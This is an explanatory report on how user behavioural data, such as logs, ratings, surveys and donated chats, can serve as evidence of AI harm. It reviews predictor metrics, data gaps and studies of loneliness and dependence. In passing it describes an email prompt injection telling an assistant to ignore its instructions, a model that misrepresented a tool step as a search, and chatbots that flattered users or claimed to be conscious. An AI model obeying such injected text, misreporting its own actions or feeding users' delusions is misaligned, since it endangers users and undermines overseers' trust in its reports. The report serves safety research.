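# User behavioural data as evidence in AI safety testing

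## What is user behavioural data, and why would AI safety testers want it?

User behavioural data is the record of what people do with an AI system. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), it includes the messages people type, when and how often they visit, the ratings they give to replies, and account events such as sign-ups and bans. It also includes the tool use that a request sets off, such as searching the web or running code. Companies collect most of this data by running the product, and they already study it to learn how people use what they sell. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* follows a sample of users from the date they signed up and counts their daily messages and the different tasks they try.

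Safety testers also want to know whether anything in the same records can predict harm. A *predictor* is a measurable signal, or a statistical model built on several signals, used to estimate the chance of a later *outcome*, which is either harm to a person or faulty behaviour by the AI model. Testers have to measure the outcome separately from the predictor. If a company flags every conversation that mentions despair, and then counts mentions of despair as the harm, the two will match whether or not the flag predicts actual harm.

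### What red teaming leaves open

Developers already look for failures before they release a model, often by red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war games, where a red team played the enemy to expose a plan's weak points. Computer security specialists adopted it from the military, and AI developers followed.

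*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, describes a hypothetical assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends that person a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and display a malicious link. If the assistant complies, the red team has shown that the failure can happen and that the developer has a vulnerability to fix. The test does not show how many such emails reach real inboxes, which users would click the link, or what they would lose. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who run into a fault by accident. This widens the range of failures they find, but because the testers still choose what to try, it cannot measure how often real users encounter those failures or how much harm results.

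A red teamer's success rate is the share of attacks that worked. Testers can't convert it into a failure rate for ordinary use without knowing how often ordinary requests resemble attacks. NIST (2025) describes a pilot evaluation in which people used the same kinds of application under two sets of instructions. One application was a meal planner. Red teamers tried to make it suggest food that broke a dietary restriction, then reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Field testers planned a meal, then answered questions, including how likely they were to cook it.

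That missing quantity is *exposure*, which is how often a given kind of situation arises in real use. Suppose a red team finds that a model gives a dangerous answer half the time when someone asks about mixing two particular medicines. If one conversation in 100 contains that question, a million conversations will produce about 5,000 dangerous answers. If one in a million contains it, the expected number is 0.5, which is 10,000 times smaller, even though the red-team finding is the same. NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are, and red teaming mostly shows whether the event is possible.

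NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), which announced the programme behind the pilot, acknowledges that red teaming gives no direct insight into what happens in regular use. Large-scale field testing can show "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. User behavioural data resembles a continuous field test that doesn't need recruited participants, but it lacks the questionnaires used in field testing.

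Red teams can also miss risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, add that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A prompt that gets a harmless reply in the laboratory may therefore get a harmful one when a user types it later.

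### Three targets of prediction

Testers studying harm from chatbots may want to predict how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which users come to psychological harm, or which users go on to hurt themselves or others. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a predictor that works for one may be useless for another.

How often a model misbehaves is a fact about the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a fault that the company calls calculator hacking, in which a model used its web browser to do arithmetic but presented the step as a search. Before releasing the next model, a tester would want to know how many of every 100,000 conversations will contain the same fault. The full log is enough to identify it, because a reader can compare what the model did with how it described the step. One way to predict the rate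 is to replay old conversations through the new model.

Psychological harm happens to a person, often slowly. Suppose a widower starts talking with a chatbot for an hour each evening. By the third month he is still typing at four in the morning, has stopped answering his daughter's calls, and believes that the chatbot passes on messages from his wife. The developer's records show when he used the chatbot and what was said, but they may contain nothing about the calls, and someone who judged each of the chatbot's replies on its own might find little wrong with most of them. To know how he is doing, somebody has to ask him, his daughter, or a clinician who has examined him. Even then it may be unclear whether the long nights made him worse or he stayed up because he was already unwell. A predictor based on his late-night use can work in either case, but the two cases call for quite different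 changes to the chatbot.

One case raises the question of whether behavioural data can predict suicide or violence. In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for what the company described as misuse in furtherance of violent activities. It considered telling the police but decided against it. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company judged the activity to fall short of its threshold for a referral, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* recounts that months later Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and herself in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Although the ban looks like a warning in hindsight, judging it as a predictor would require knowing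 how many other accounts drew the same flag and belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

### Four measures, on 1,000 invented conversations

A small example can define the few standard measures testers use to describe how good a predictor is. Suppose a developer has people read 1,000 conversations, and they find 20 in which the model claims to have done something it did not do. An automatic predictor looks only at what users did, such as giving a thumbs-down or repeating a request. It flags 50 conversations as likely to contain this fault, and 15 of those 50 do.

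| | Fault present | Fault absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is in the whole population. Here it is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%.

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, which here is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the predictor flags, which here is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the developer requires stronger signs before flagging a case, fewer of the flags will be false, but the predictor will miss more real cases.

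Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the predictor sorts correctly, is a poor measure of a predictor when the outcome is rare. This predictor gets 15 + 945 = 960 conversations right, or 96%. A predictor that never flagged anything would get 980 right, or 98%, but find no faults.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted rates match the rates later observed. It applies when a predictor gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A predictor can be well calibrated for a whole population but badly calibrated for groups within it. Suppose this one assigns a 21% chance of the fault to each flagged conversation and a 1% chance to each of the others. That predicts 50 × 0.21 = 10.5 faults in the first group and 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 in the second, or 20 in total. The readers found 20 faults, so the overall prediction is exactly right, but the prediction for each group is wrong. The true rate is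 30% among flagged conversations and 5 ÷ 950, or about 0.5%, among the rest.

In the invented example, somebody read all 1,000 conversations, which seldom happens in real testing. A developer who checks only the 50 flagged ones learns the precision but not the recall or the base rate, because the five missed faults are among the other 950. A spot check could easily miss them too, since a random sample of 100 unflagged conversations would contain, on average, only about half of one missed fault.

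### Predicting for a population and for a named person

Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on how the developer plans to use the flags. One use is to estimate the total number of faults. Suppose the predictor again raises 50 flags in a new batch of 1,000 similar conversations. The developer can expect 50 × 0.30 = 15 of those flags to be real faults and, with recall of 75%, 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 faults in the whole batch. This estimate can be accurate even though most of the flags are false and nobody knows which conversations contain the other five faults. However, it depends on precision and recall staying the same between batches, and precision in particular changes when the base rate does.

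Developers can use population estimates like these to decide whether to release the model, judge whether the new version is worse than the old one, and choose which fault to fix first. They can do this without knowing who the users are, because they can still count the faults after removing account details from the conversations.

Suppose the table instead describes 1,000 people, and a flag means that the predictor expects that person to come to harm. A developer who contacts everyone flagged will reach 15 people who need help and 35 who do not, and will miss five who do. Arithmetic cannot cancel out the 35 mistaken contacts, because each one affects a particular person. Even a well-calibrated score cannot show whether a particular person will come to harm. A 30% risk means that about 30 of every 100 people with that score will come to harm, but it does not identify which 30.

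How much the mistakes matter depends on what follows a flag. Sending a helpline number does very little harm to someone flagged wrongly, but a police visit can do a great deal. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its high threshold, telling CityNews that officers arriving unannounced can cause distress and that referrals raise privacy concerns. The problem is far worse than in the table for outcomes as rare as a mass shooting, because even a good predictor will raise mostly false flags. A developer might therefore forecast quite accurately how many of its users will be in crisis next month and still have no sound basis for identifying any one of them.

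### Who holds the data, and how much of it there is

AI developers hold most user behavioural data. Conversations between real users and a released model, known as deployment traffic, usually pass through the developer's servers, and outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI concedes that developers have better access to realistic conversations than external auditors do, because the data is private. Bengio and colleagues describe the same imbalance for other kinds of evidence, such as safety problems that came up during development and internal test results.

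But developers do not see everything. Many companies build their own products on somebody else's model, and Rao and colleagues point out that the developer may then learn how people use the model only if those companies monitor it and share what they find. Privacy promises to business customers can keep this information from the developer, and so can the law, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent. A person who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer need not send the developer any records. Some of the most telling facts never enter a chat log. In the Tumbler Ridge case, The Straits Times reports, the police had earlier removed guns from the home, which were later returned, and knew of a history of mental health problems.

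The developers hold an enormous amount of user data. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* puts Google's Gemini app and Meta AI at about a billion monthly users each, though monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable. At that scale, even rare events affect many people. Something that happens to one ChatGPT user in a million each week happens to about 1,200 people a week. A tester who studied 10,000 randomly chosen users would have roughly a 1% chance of including even one of them.

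## Which kinds of user data are available, and what does each leave out?

Besides developers' logs, researchers use surveys, records that users provide, and reports from people who were harmed or from their families. Each kind of data provides evidence about some harms but is nearly useless for studying others.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Harms it could bear on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
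| Users' messages | Developer | Psychological harm, self-harm, violence | Anything the person did not type |
| The model's replies | Developer | Model misbehaviour, psychological harm | What the person did with the reply |
| Timing, length and frequency of use | Developer, sometimes the user's phone | Psychological harm | What the conversation was about |
| Ratings such as thumbs-up | Developer | Model misbehaviour | The views of everyone who never rates |
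| Account events | Developer | Self-harm, violence | What the person does on other accounts |
| Histories across conversations | Developer, and users who export them | Psychological harm, self-harm, violence | Other chatbots |
| Tool-use records of AI agents | Developer, or the business running the agent | Model misbehaviour | The state of the files and websites involved |
| Donated logs | Researchers | Psychological harm | People who refuse, and chats that donors hold back |
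| Public chat datasets | Anyone | Model misbehaviour | Usually who the users were, and how they fared |
| Surveys | Researchers and developers | Psychological harm | An accurate record of use |
| Incident and clinical reports | Researchers, clinicians | Psychological harm, self-harm, violence | The users who came to no harm |

### What the logs can show

Text is the richest of these records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness and dependence. The classifiers covered both sides of the conversation, looking for things such as requests for support in the user's messages and pet names in the model's replies.

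Testers need both sides of the conversation. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked donated conversations to a questionnaire on depressive symptoms that the 766 donors had filled in. ChatGPT's replies, taken alone, differed between donors with more and fewer symptoms. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* used young people's keystrokes in AI apps. Keystroke data can cover several companies' apps at once, but it leaves out the chatbots' replies.

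Timing data is easier to collect but much harder to interpret, and even the choice of unit matters. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial, measured use in minutes per day because people may exchange messages at a different pace in speech than in text. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, though a few used the chatbot for far longer.

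Timing data can mislead badly without the text of the messages. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, used ChatGPT to help with their answers. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to records of 712,930 tasks. In 12,564 of those tasks, the worker sent ChatGPT a message while the task was open. A language model labelled the messages, and by its labels ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 7,100 of these tasks. Timestamps alone would have overstated the number of assisted tasks by more than three-quarters. Late-night use is also ambiguous without the text, since a person may be awake at 3 a.m. because of anxiety, a night shift or a baby.

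Ratings record what users thought of a reply, but only when they chose to rate it. A high rating also doesn't rule out harm. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users can give higher ratings to replies that decide a personal matter for them.

Account events include bans and links between parents' and teenagers' accounts. A ban records what the company noticed and decided, as in the Van Rootselaar case, so it cannot serve as a separate measure of harm. A banned user can also sign up again under another address. A link to a parent's account gives the developer good reason to think that the user is a minor, but the developer has no such evidence for a teenager who gave a false age and told no one.

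Some signs appear only across many of one person's conversations. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues note that someone who keeps returning for support may look ordinary in any single exchange. Following such a person requires an identifier. Phang and colleagues kept an identifier for each user, so they could track about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months while storing only the classifiers' labels. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by the OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, forecasts faults using data with account-linked identifiers removed, so it cannot show whether the same person met a fault every week.

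AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, also leave logs of the commands they issued and the results that came back. If an agent deletes a folder, the log shows the command, but the developer may never see the computer itself and so may not know whether the folder held the only copy of someone's accounts. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to replay agents' work, because the outcome of each step depended on files and services outside the log.

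### Who is missing from a developer's data

Developers' own studies leave out large groups of users. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded Temporary Chats (conversations that users choose not to keep in their history), employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with a file attached. They describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained.

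The excluded conversations probably differ from the rest. A fault that arises when a model summarises an uploaded contract would rarely appear in that sample. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes in regular chats may switch to a temporary chat to ask about his drinking. Researchers can't tell from the remaining data whether exclusions like these make the measured rates too high or too low.

A developer may store an opted-out user's chats to run the service but lack permission to use them for research. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer retains nothing, so there would be no conversation to examine even after a serious incident.

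Logs from one chatbot also miss what people do on others. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers, 312 of whom (76.5%) said they used another chatbot more than once a month. The researchers had none of those other logs. Someone who spends an hour a night on ChatGPT and two on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, looks like a moderate user to both companies. Counting accounts can also miscount people, because some people keep separate work and personal accounts and some couples share a login.

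Smaller design choices also leave out data. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English. The voice mode they were studying had first appeared on phones, but they offered their survey on ChatGPT's website, so people who never opened the website could not answer.

### Donated logs and the people who give them

Outside researchers usually have to ask users for their records. European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the histories of 300 ChatGPT users. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used full account exports from 36 American undergraduates, who each received $10. Donors who give a full export can't pick out only their more presentable conversations, but they can still delete some beforehand.

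In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and offered an extra $20 to anyone who would also share chat logs. Donors had to install a browser extension, then chose which conversations to send and could black out sensitive passages first. Only 237 people (21%) took part. Cheng and colleagues used a tool that labelled each person's messages and sent the researchers only the labels. This is easier for donors to accept, but nobody can check a doubtful label against the original text.

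Many people refuse to share their data, whatever the collection method. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues started from 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, of whom 767 completed the original study and donated their histories. When the researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific records, 425 agreed. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* reports compliance rates of 13% to 35% when researchers ask people for usage records from their phones.

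Low participation matters little if donors resemble everyone else. The 425 people who agreed to the second request used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who did not, with a median of 0.252 conversations a day against 0.259. But all 767 had already donated once, so the comparison can't show whether donors resemble the 2,117 eligible people who never donated a log.

Zhang and colleagues provide the more useful check because they had survey answers from both donors and non-donors. Donors were more likely to be single, had used Character.AI for longer, disclosed more about themselves to chatbots, and reported lower well-being. The paper is inconsistent about intensity of use. More intense users donated less often according to its regression table, but more often according to the accompanying text.

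Researchers don't have to recruit anyone to use public chat datasets, but these come from volunteers too. WildChat, the best-known large one, over-represents heavy users and has no demographic details. Cheng and colleagues used it without 1.5 million conversations that a filter had marked as toxic, which are among those a safety tester might most want to read. ThoughtTrace, a newer dataset, includes demographics but has only 2,155 conversations.

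### Correcting for who donates

Researchers can adjust for differences in age or sex between donors and other users by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Unmeasured differences are harder to adjust for. For example, people might donate because they worry about their chatbot use, and people with that worry might also tend to have lower well-being. A link between donors' logs and their well-being could then partly reflect who chose to donate.

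Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, to deal with this. It has two equations. The first uses everyone in the survey and estimates each person's chance of donating from facts known about all of them, such as age. The second uses only the donors and relates their logs to their well-being, with an added correction:

expected well-being of a donor = ordinary prediction + c × λ

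Here λ = φ(a) ÷ Φ(a), where *a* is the person's score from the first equation, Φ(a) is the resulting chance of donating, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*. λ is about 1.37 for someone with a 21% chance of donating and about 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance. The correction is larger for the unlikely donor because someone who donates despite a low predicted chance probably had a strong reason that the survey did not capture. The number *c* is estimated from the data. If those hidden reasons tend to go with low well-being, *c* is negative, and the model attributes that part of the low well-being to the decision to donate instead of to what the logs contain.

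The method works best when some factor affects donation but has no other connection with well-being. Researchers could create such a factor by offering randomly chosen people a larger payment. Zhang and colleagues had no such factor, because every variable in their donation equation (length of time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status) was also in their well-being equation. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unmeasured reasons follow a bell curve.

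The corrected estimates are also imprecise. In the full survey, being single was associated with well-being 0.47 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.62 lower. Among log donors, the corrected estimate was 0.24 points lower, with an interval from 0.97 lower to 0.48 higher. The smaller sample accounts for part of this imprecision. Modelling who donates also cannot recover conversations that donors withheld.

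### What people report and what the logs show

Asking people how much they use a chatbot would avoid most of these difficulties, but research on older media suggests their answers would be inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both self-reports and logs, mostly for phones and social media. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants in total, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Logged use therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in reported use (0.38 squared).

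Questionnaires about *problematic* use, which ask about things like loss of control, were less closely correlated with actual use, at 0.25. This doesn't necessarily make them poor measures of problematic use, since a person can have an unhealthy relationship with a device without using it for long. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers cannot correct self-reports by adding a standard amount.

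The accuracy of people's estimates of their own use may depend on when they are asked. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents had an app on their phones that recorded social media use. Their estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours, compared with a recorded 1.64, but when researchers asked again after the recording period, the average was 1.63. Close averages can still hide large individual errors. The past-year estimates also had a small correlation with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but recorded use did not, so a study with only the survey would have found a link that was absent from the phone records.

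Researchers have compared what people think they use chatbots for with what they type. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people to rank eight roles that a chatbot might play in personal matters, such as making a decision for them or laying out the options. A model grader (a language model instructed to label text by a written rubric) then labelled the 140,834 messages in the participants' donated chat histories by role. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Having the chatbot decide was the most common role in the logs but came fourth in the self-reports. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, because the grader disagreed with human experts on a sizeable minority of test messages.

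The gap was wider among the Prolific workers. When Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked a general sample whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, 11.3% said yes. In the donated logs, 68.4% of workers had done so at least once. The two samples were different, and all the log donors used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey group. Weekly use cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every "yes" in the survey came from a weekly user, the rate among weekly users would be only about 18%. The donors were also experienced workers with about 1,750 recorded tasks each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once.

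Embarrassment seems to explain little of it. The researchers gave other participants lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so that no one had to admit to any particular one. The estimate rose only to 14.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people may have forgotten using ChatGPT, since it had helped with only 1% of the logged tasks. People also seem to misjudge their future use. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, had one group predict whether they would use AI for a set of simple tasks and watched another group do them. The predicted rate of use was 33%, and the actual rate was 47%.

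Surveys and logs sometimes give different results because they measure different things. In the Character.AI study, 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, while 92.9% of those who donated logs had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Someone who mostly plays fantasy games and once asked a character for comfort would count toward the second figure but not the first.

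Surveys are the only way to reach many of the people whom logs miss. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* drew on panels recruited by random sampling of American households and asked 12- to 21-year-olds whether they had sought advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous. The answers covered every chatbot, and the sample included young people who had never used one.

### What happened to the person

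Incident reports describe cases in which someone came to harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 accounts from people affected or people who knew them. The form for second-hand accounts includes a question about how the person's behaviour or emotions changed, which no chat log records. ChatGPT featured in 126 of the reports and Character.AI in 15, but ChatGPT has so many users that it could appear in more reports even if it were the safer of the two. The accounts also cannot show how often harm occurs, because users who came to no harm do not file reports.

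Chat logs cover unharmed users as well as harmed ones, but they don't show what happens after a person closes the app. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, for example, could see ChatGPT's answers to paid questionnaires but not whether the workers submitted them. To study depression or suicide attempts, a tester would have to link the chats to a later interview, medical file or death record, which requires knowing whose chats they are.

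Few studies have come close to this. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues measured depressive symptoms only once, covering the previous two weeks, so they could not tell whether a pattern in someone's older conversations came before or after the symptoms. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the research on teenagers as mostly one-time studies, case reports and self-reports. In *Navigating the uncharted*, the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges a lack of reliable data on how and why people use advanced AI in different sectors, and what effects this has.

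Researchers can follow users over time, but many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Of these, 439 (37.1%) replied, and the study used a Heckman correction to account for the rest. Among those who replied, 108 said they had stopped using chatbots altogether. A developer's logs would show only that these people's accounts had become inactive, as they would if the users had moved to a rival app or died.

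## Which patterns of use go with psychological harm?

The largest studies of chatbots and psychological harm use questionnaires to measure loneliness, dependence and general well-being. Other studies cover people who became delusional or suicidal, but their samples are small and include only people who came to harm. The evidence is fair for mild harm in large groups but limited for severe harm, and a signal that indicates one may not indicate the other.

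### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of people who used the feature. Heavy users had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. In November 2024 the researchers offered both groups an 11-question survey, and 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 others completed it.

The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The groups differed more in their conversations, where every classifier for emotional cues fired more often for heavy users and some, such as the one for pet names, fired more than twice as often.

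Even among heavy users, a few people accounted for a large share of the emotional talk. The typical person among the roughly 6,000 tracked set off most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations or never. People in the top tenth set them off regularly, and a handful did so in more than half of their conversations. These people would barely show up in an average over all users.

The researchers also fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of emotional cues to see whether it was rising. The rate stayed flat or fell for most people and rose for a small group. OpenAI knew too little about the users in this group to say whether the chatbot or events in their lives had caused the rise.

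About 400 people had both survey answers and classifier results. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that the classifiers flagged for signs of loneliness or dependence, which suggests that the classifiers detect real differences between users. But calling a chatbot a friend is an attitude and may not harm the person. The researchers needed to question people at the start and again later to find out how they fared.

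### What the four-week trial randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

The trial had four outcomes, all from questionnaires:

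| Outcome | Scale | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | The person feels isolated |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | The person has more contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | The person feels a need for the chatbot and distress without it |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | The person uses the chatbot compulsively, with bad consequences |

The researchers measured the first two before the trial began. They didn't measure dependence and problematic use until after a week of chatting, so they missed any change in those during that week.

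Each participant was randomly assigned a type of chatbot and a daily task. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. For the daily task, some participants got personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others got impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

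The differences between these groups were small. With time spent held constant, people with the neutral voice ended 0.04 points less lonely and 0.07 points less dependent on the chatbot than people with text, and people with the engaging voice ended 0.03 points less lonely and 0.11 points less dependent. People with personal prompts ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

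Adjusting for time spent makes these comparisons weaker evidence, even though the researchers assigned the groups at random. Daily use then differed, from 4.35 minutes for text to 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. The adjusted figures in effect compare a text user who chatted for six minutes with an engaging-voice user who did the same. Six minutes was typical with the engaging voice but long for text, so the text user may have wanted company more to begin with.

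Dropouts could also distort the results. The nine groups finished at similar sizes, with 109 people on average and 99 in the smallest, so no condition seems to have lost many more people than the others. But the people who left one group may have differed from those who left another.

### What the trial only observed

Participants chose how long to chat beyond their daily task, and their averages ranged from about one minute a day to almost 28. After adjustment for starting scores, age and gender, those who spent longer ended up lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and reported more dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04).

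None of the four results is likely to be due to chance, but the link is weak. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, found a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (0.217 squared). When they sorted participants into tenths by total use, the highest tenths showed the clearest declines in socialising and rises in dependence.

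Participants' starting scores were much stronger predictors. A participant who began one point lonelier than another finished, on average, about 0.88 points lonelier. The matching figures were 0.87 for socialising, 0.76 for dependence and 0.72 for problematic use. Past use of companion chatbots such as those on Character.AI was also associated with higher dependence at the end, though Fang and colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory. To forecast a user's loneliness next month, a developer would do better to ask how lonely the user is now than to study the logs.

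The trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because it had no group without a chatbot. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but holidays or the time of year could have caused either change.

### What people use a chatbot for

Total time doesn't distinguish someone who spends an hour a day on tax questions from someone who spends an hour a day on a simulated marriage. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI and separated how intensely they used chatbots from whether they used them for companionship.

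More intense use was associated with higher well-being (coefficient 0.27), but people who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower than others with the same intensity of use (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70 lower). That difference is about as large as the one between single people and those in relationships in the same analysis.

The link between companionship use and lower well-being is fairly robust, because it appeared in all three of the researchers' measures: people's stated main reason for use, a language model's classification of how they described their favourite chatbot, and the share of companionship sessions in the 237 donated chat histories. The intensity result is less robust. It disappeared among the people who donated their chat histories, where the coefficient was −0.08 and could easily have been zero.

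Zhang and colleagues also measured intensity of use, whereas the ChatGPT trial measured time. Only two of the seven questions on their scale covered the number of chatbots and the hours spent. The other five asked about emotional connection and daily routine, including pride in using chatbots. A cheerful, enthusiastic user could score high without spending very long on chatbots, so the positive result does not contradict the finding that people who spent more time on ChatGPT fared worse.

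For people who named companionship as their main reason, the gap in well-being was wider if they also used chatbots intensely or disclosed more about themselves. Neither pattern appeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots. About 61% of the more revealing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, which is cause for concern. But people in distress have more distress to reveal, so disclosure may be a sign of existing low well-being.

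### Frequency, growth and session length

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. They asked separately how often participants used chatbots, whether their use had changed, how long a typical session lasted and when they had started. They also asked how strongly participants agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots.

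Frequency of use had the strongest correlation with feeling dependent (0.53), followed by change in use (0.35). The 74 people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot. The other 216 typically used them several times a week and said their use had increased a little. The groups did not differ clearly in session length or time since first use. The paper notes that current legislation on companion chatbots treats long sessions as the warning sign.

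The result is suggestive but calls for caution, because all the answers were self-reports and people estimate their use of technology badly. The researchers also counted a difference between the groups only if it was large as well as statistically significant, so they may have discounted a modest link with session length. More seriously, many participants described dependence as using a chatbot constantly and turning to it first. If people judge their dependence by how often they use a chatbot, frequency is not separate from the outcome it is meant to predict.

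This dependence may also differ considerably from the kind in the ChatGPT trial. People who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. When asked whether they were *emotionally* dependent on chatbots, their typical answer was the lowest option, the same as everyone else's. Many were worried about schoolwork, coding skills and decisions. A predictor of loneliness may miss problems like that of a student who can no longer start an essay without ChatGPT, and vice versa.

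People who post about chatbot addiction describe a similar loss of control. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) sorted 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums on AI harms and found that trouble with self-regulation was the most common theme. They had no record of how much the posters used chatbots.

### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

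Researchers need conversation logs to study how someone comes to believe that a chatbot has become conscious, because questionnaires about loneliness are unlikely to reveal this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, uses 391,562 messages obtained from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, or from their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

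The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, each describing something that a user or chatbot might do in a message. They cut these to 28:

- Six codes cover flattery and agreement by the chatbot, such as claiming that the user's ideas have historic importance.
- Four cover romantic interest or friendship, expressed by either side.
- Eight cover suicide, self-harm and violence: the user's thoughts of harm and the chatbot's responses to them.
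- Eight cover delusional content, such as a claim by the chatbot to be conscious, or a user's belief in such a claim.
- Two cover the user's isolation and any mental health diagnosis that the user mentions.

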